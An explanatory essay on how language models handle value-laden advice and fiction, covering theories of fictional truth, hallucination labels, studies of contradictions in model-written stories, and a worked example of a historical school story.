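A reasoned recommendation is the most useful of the three to someone who has to decide, and its assumptions are open to criticism. For example, "If you think investors share responsibility for what a company does, avoid oil shares" makes clear which value the advice depends on. But users may adopt the conclusion without considering the condition. A recommendation tied to the user's own preferences is usually best for a personal decision like the loan. On a public controversy, it is safer to set out the main views by default and argue for one if the user asks.

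Developers' published guidance is broadly consistent with this. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In a summary of it, OpenAI writes that models should help users make their own best decisions, avoid steering them with an agenda and default to objectivity. The headings of the February 2025 version, listed in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, include expressing uncertainty, stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions when appropriate.

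Each heading also has a level that determines who can override it. Taking an objective point of view is a user-level default, so a user can request a one-sided argument. Providing information "without giving regulated advice" is at the developer level, so changing it is up to the company that builds a product on the model. For the loan question, a model following this guidance could explain how to compare the two options, but it should be wary of telling the user to put $10,000 into a particular fund.

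Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. In its summary of Claude's constitution, it asks for high standards of honesty and for skill in making real decisions, including those involving moral uncertainty and disagreement. It concedes in *Claude's Constitution* that Claude's behaviour might not always match these ideals. On politics, Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic trains Claude for "political even-handedness", which includes treating competing viewpoints with equal depth and engagement. This equal treatment doesn't have to extend to the factual claims behind the viewpoints. A reply about oil shares can give both moral positions the same space and still correct a false figure for a company's emissions.

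## Stories: invention, consistency and real-world claims

A model gives bad advice if it makes up a user's interest rate, but it has to make things up to write a story. If it writes that a fictional lighthouse keeper named Mara had kept the light for thirty years, no outside record can contradict it because Mara doesn't exist. The model can still ignore the request, contradict earlier pages or misreport a real event, so some sentences in a story need checking.

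### Why an invented detail isn't a hallucination

In *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, the philosopher John Searle (1975) distinguishes asserting something from pretending to assert it. Someone who asserts that a lighthouse burned down commits to its truth and to being able to give evidence for it. A novelist who writes the same sentence makes neither commitment. She only pretends to assert it, and she isn't lying, because she doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

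On this account, an invented detail isn't a hallucination because nobody has claimed it is true. The account depends on the author's intentions, and it is debatable whether a language model has any. A grader can avoid that debate by looking at the request, since a user who asks for a story knows not to read it as a report. If the model added Mara to a list of real lighthouse keepers, the same invention would be a false claim.

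A common objection is that pretence doesn't explain what makes a text fiction. Someone who mimics a pompous colleague also pretends to assert things, but isn't telling a story. Critics say that a storyteller also invites the audience to imagine events. The conclusion about Mara is the same on both views, because inviting people to imagine her isn't claiming that she existed.

Stories can also carry serious messages. Cyzman (2015), in *Is There a Problem about Fictional Discourse?*, points out that Searle ended his article by admitting that no general theory explained how pretended assertions convey such messages. This gap matters to a grader because a reader could learn something false and dangerous from a story whose events are all invented, such as one in which a child with type 1 diabetes throws away her insulin and recovers.

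Some researchers call useful inventions hallucinations. In *Valuable Hallucinations*, Chen and Wang (2025) use the title phrase for claims that aren't true now but could become true. In their example, a user asks how chemists use "CCCC formulas", which don't exist, and the model explains them in detail. Even if the explanation is inspiring, it answers a factual question with falsehoods, so it is an ordinary hallucination. If the user had asked for ideas for new formulas, the same text could have been a good answer. They also report that a different prompt raised the valuable share of hallucinations from 6.5% to 7.9%, but this was only because the total fell from 124 to 101 while the number of valuable ones stayed at eight.

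### What is true in a story

"Mara is a lighthouse keeper" is false about the real world but true in her story. The philosopher David Lewis explained this in his 1978 article *Truth in Fiction* using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Roughly, a claim is true in a story if it is true in the worlds where someone tells the story as known fact and everything else is as much like our world as possible. Readers can therefore assume Mara needs sleep, even if no sentence mentions it.

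Lewis's account fits the three labels that Liu and colleagues use for claims. A claim is true if it holds in all of these worlds, false if it holds in none, and unknown if it holds in only some. Mara's shoe size is unknown, because nothing in the story settles it.

The main difficulty is a story that contradicts itself. Arthur Conan Doyle put Dr Watson's war wound in his shoulder in one Sherlock Holmes story and in his leg in another. If Watson has only one wound, no possible world fits both stories. Every claim about Watson then counts as true, because no world that fits the stories makes it false. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) describes Lewis's reply, which is to consider revised versions that stay close to the original. It also cites a later extension that adds impossible worlds so that the theory can cover stories that defy logic on purpose.

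A model asked where Watson was wounded should therefore give both places. When it writes a new Holmes story, it can choose either one but should then stick to it.

### Writing a story and answering questions about one

Liu and colleagues' example of Freedonia shows why the two tasks need different rules. A user says that Freedonia lies on the east coast above New York and asks for its capital. According to a retrieved document, Freedonia is a fictional country from the 1933 Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup* and has no real capital. The model replies that the capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast, and that Freedonia has two million people. Liu and colleagues label the claims about the capital and its location false and the population claim unknown.

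These labels mix two standards of truth. The claim about the capital is labeled false because the document says there is no real capital, while the claim about the population is labeled unknown because it is judged by the fictional world. A grader should apply the same standard to both. If the question is about real geography, the whole reply is wrong. If it is about the film, the claim about the capital should also be checked against the film.

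Suppose the user asks how many people live in Freedonia, and the film never gives a number. The correct answer is "the film doesn't specify a number". This is more informative than "I don't know", which could mean that the film gives a number and the model can't recall it. Extra knowledge wouldn't supply a number, but being sure that none is given requires knowledge of the whole film.

The figure "two million" would not count as a hallucination under Liu and colleagues' definition, which covers only false claims, but the reply also falsely implies that the film gives this figure. If the user instead asks for a new story set in Freedonia, the model can give the country two million people without making an error. The figure is then a fact of the new story, and later chapters have to be consistent with it.

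### What a story can still get wrong

Ahuja and colleagues list five kinds of plot hole: contradictions of established facts, out-of-character behaviour, real-world errors such as anachronisms, impossible events, and unresolved storylines. Sorting errors by what they conflict with is more useful for judging a model's story.

| Conflict with | Example |
|---|---|
| The request | The parent wanted a keeper who is afraid of the dark, and Mara isn't |
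| An established fictional world | In a new Sherlock Holmes story, Watson has never been a soldier |
| Earlier pages | Mara's only brother drowns in chapter two and visits her in chapter five |
| The real world, where the genre promises accuracy | In a realistic historical novel, a character telephones London in 1850 |

Any of these can be deliberate. The brother may have faked his death, and the telephone would fit in a story about time travel. A grader has to read on before calling the visit an error.

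Searle noticed that an author's commitments to the real world depend on the genre. If Holmes and Watson travelled from Baker Street to Paddington Station by an impossible route, Conan Doyle would have made a mistake, even though neither man existed. The same route would be fine in a fairy tale. When the genre is unclear, the user's purpose is a better guide. A story for a history lesson needs more checking than a bedtime story.

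### Detecting contradictions

Ahuja and colleagues tested whether models can spot contradictions by planting them in old fairy tales, myths and other short stories. A model took a fact from the opening and rewrote the story as if that fact were false. A program then joined the original opening to the rewritten remainder. Human annotators accepted about 70% of the results as real contradictions, which gave 207 altered stories to mix with 207 originals. The stories averaged 731 words.

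The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correctly judged whether a story had a contradiction 76% of the time. Nine English students who read a sample of 50 stories did equally well. On a second set of stories, averaging 2,703 words, OpenAI's o1 did best with 61%, compared with about 50% for guessing. These models are now old, but their mistakes are still worth testing for. Some models treated a character's bluff as a contradiction or objected to magic in a fairy tale.

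Ahuja and colleagues then had Claude check stories written by other models. It flagged 14% of the original tales, but between 27% and 53% of the modern retellings. Some of these flags will be false alarms, so the increase is better evidence than the rates. Summaries of stories also had more apparent contradictions. In one tale, a dragon begins a year-long sleep, his brothers wake him, and he chases a prince. A model's summary left out the brothers, so the dragon seemed to chase the prince while still asleep.

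The longer a story is, the more chances a model has to forget what it has already written. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and used another model to look for contradictions. The paper reported 0.11 contradictions per 10,000 words for GPT-5, 0.31 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Errors in details and timelines were the most common. On average, almost a third of the story separated a contradiction about geography from the fact it contradicted.

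The true error rates are probably higher, since the judge found just 550 of the 1,000 errors the researchers planted in 200 stories. Two professional web novelists found only 171, so human readers aren't a reliable check either.

Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, used a different judge and found far higher rates. GPT-5.6 Luna made about eight contradictions per 10,000 words when it wrote a story in one go. Luna is newer than GPT-5 and unlikely to contradict itself seventy times as often, so most of the difference must come from the judge and the way each team counted. Rates from different studies are therefore not comparable.

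Wan and Chen also found that a judge that reads a whole novel reports fewer errors per word as the novel gets longer, because it can't list them all. They therefore asked the judge to look for contradictions only in roughly the last 10,000 words, using everything earlier as evidence.

The system keeps a record of each character's current situation, past events, and plot setups that haven't yet been resolved, such as a planted clue. The model updates the record after every chapter and can reread earlier chapters. The table shows contradictions per 10,000 words for this system and for a method that rewrites a summary of the story after each chapter.

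| Model | Memory | 10,000-word stories | 100,000-word stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Summary | 9.2 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Record | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Summary | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Record | 6.8 | 7.2 |

The record made no real difference to Luna's short stories but helped a lot with its long ones. It works as a written reference world, so a model can look up whether Mara's brother is dead instead of estimating how likely it is.

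### How predictable models' stories are

*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) compared models with human writers, using stories from the *New Yorker* and from workshops for skilled writers. Each model read a story up to a certain point and wrote the next sentence. The same model then scored its own sentence and the writer's by the average negative log-probability of their tokens, which is higher for less probable text. Across 28 versions of open models, the writer's sentence typically scored two to four times as high as the model's. Training models to follow instructions usually widened the gap.

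Much of this gap comes from having models score their own text, to which they tend to assign high probability. When a separate model scored sentences from four of the models, the ratio fell to between 1.02 and 1.16. Another of Sui's measures, which was more robust, compares how probable a sentence is with and without the story so far. By this measure, the models' sentences followed more predictably from what came before. In a separate comparison, this difference was about 25% larger for creative writing than for essays or news.

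"Uncertainty" is a slightly misleading name for what Sui measured. The results show that professional prose is harder to predict, but not how unsure its writers were, since a novelist can know exactly what happens next and still surprise the reader.

Sui also found that less predictable sentences tended to get better ratings. The link is weak, with average correlations of 0.07 for human writing and 0.11 for models' writing, so predictability explains at most about 1% of the variation in ratings. In about a third of the comparisons, ratings peaked at a high level of surprise and then fell. A model trained on experts' preferences gave the ratings, and Sui didn't check them with human readers.

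In *The Geometry of Creative Variability*, Garces Arias, Rodemann and Heumann (2025) looked at whole stories instead. They took 500 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, each with ten stories by different people. Four small models wrote ten stories per prompt under each of five sampling settings, 100,000 in total. For each set of ten, the researchers measured how much the stories differed in meaning, vocabulary and grammar, and plotted the three numbers as a point. They then compared the region covered by the human points with the region for each model and setting. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the best combination of model and setting scored 0.434.

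The regions for instruction-tuned models averaged 172% of the human size, while those for base models averaged 49%. A large region only means that the amount of variety changes a lot from prompt to prompt. A model whose stories were extremely varied on every prompt would cover a tiny region. The result therefore need not conflict with Sui's finding that instruction tuning makes prose more predictable. Garces Arias and colleagues describe the variation between sampling settings as epistemic, although changing a setting gives a model no new knowledge. They acknowledge that their measures can't separate creativity from random variation.

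### Why withholding uncertain text would damage fiction

Suppose a model writes ten openings for the lighthouse story and gives the keeper a different name each time. The semantic entropy of the names, which measures their spread over different answers, is 2.30, the maximum for ten samples, but none of the names is wrong. A system that withheld everything with high entropy would remove the keeper's name, her past and most of the plot. It would keep whatever the model writes every time, which is likely to include clichés.

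In one prompt used by Garces Arias and colleagues, the last person on Earth hears a knock at the door. One human continuation has a voice announce a pizza delivery, while the models' continuations have the survivor walk nervously to the door. An entropy rule would favour the models' more predictable version. It would also miss a historical error that a model repeats in every sample, because repeated answers have low entropy.

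High entropy carries some information about mistakes. In two Qwen models, Li and colleagues found that passages with contradictions had 12% and 19% higher entropy than the stories as a whole. They suggest using high entropy to trigger a check, which is much safer than deleting the text because a check leaves good sentences unchanged. But most of the flagged sentences would be fine. Suppose a story has 500 sentences and seven of them contain contradictions. If the system checks the 50 sentences with the highest entropy, at least 43 of them will be fine, even if it catches all seven errors.

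### One historical story, detail by detail

Suppose a teacher writes:

> Write a short story for our school's history week about Amelia Earhart's landing in Ireland in 1932, told by the farmhand who met her. Keep the history accurate. My great-grandmother Rose saw the plane come down, so please put her in it.

The request allows invention and promises accuracy in the same story, so the model has to treat its details differently.

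| Detail | What the model should do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The farmhand's thoughts as the plane circles | Invent | Readers expect a narrator to have thoughts, and no source could supply them |
| A dog that runs from the noise | Invent | It changes nothing that pupils need to learn |
| The date and place of the landing | Check | The teacher wants accurate history |
| The make and colour of the plane | Check, or leave out | A pupil could look it up, but the story works without it |
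| What Earhart and the farmhand said | Check any recorded words and invent the rest | Pupils may take the dialogue as a quotation |
| Whether the narrator has the real farmhand's name | Ask | The teacher may not want invented thoughts for a real local man |
| Rose's age and where she was standing | Ask | Probably only her family knows |

The model whose biography of Earhart put the landing in County Cork would make the same mistake here. If it can't check the place, it can write "a field", or "a field in the north of Ireland" if it is sure of that much. Both fit naturally into a story, unlike a hedge such as "I think it was near Cork", which readers would take as the farmhand's poor memory rather than a warning from the model.

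Doubts about the history therefore belong in a note outside the story:

> I made up the dog and most of the conversation. I left out the plane's colour because I couldn't confirm it. The narrator has no name yet. Should I use the real farmhand's? I've left a gap for Rose's scene. How old was she, and where was she when she saw the plane?
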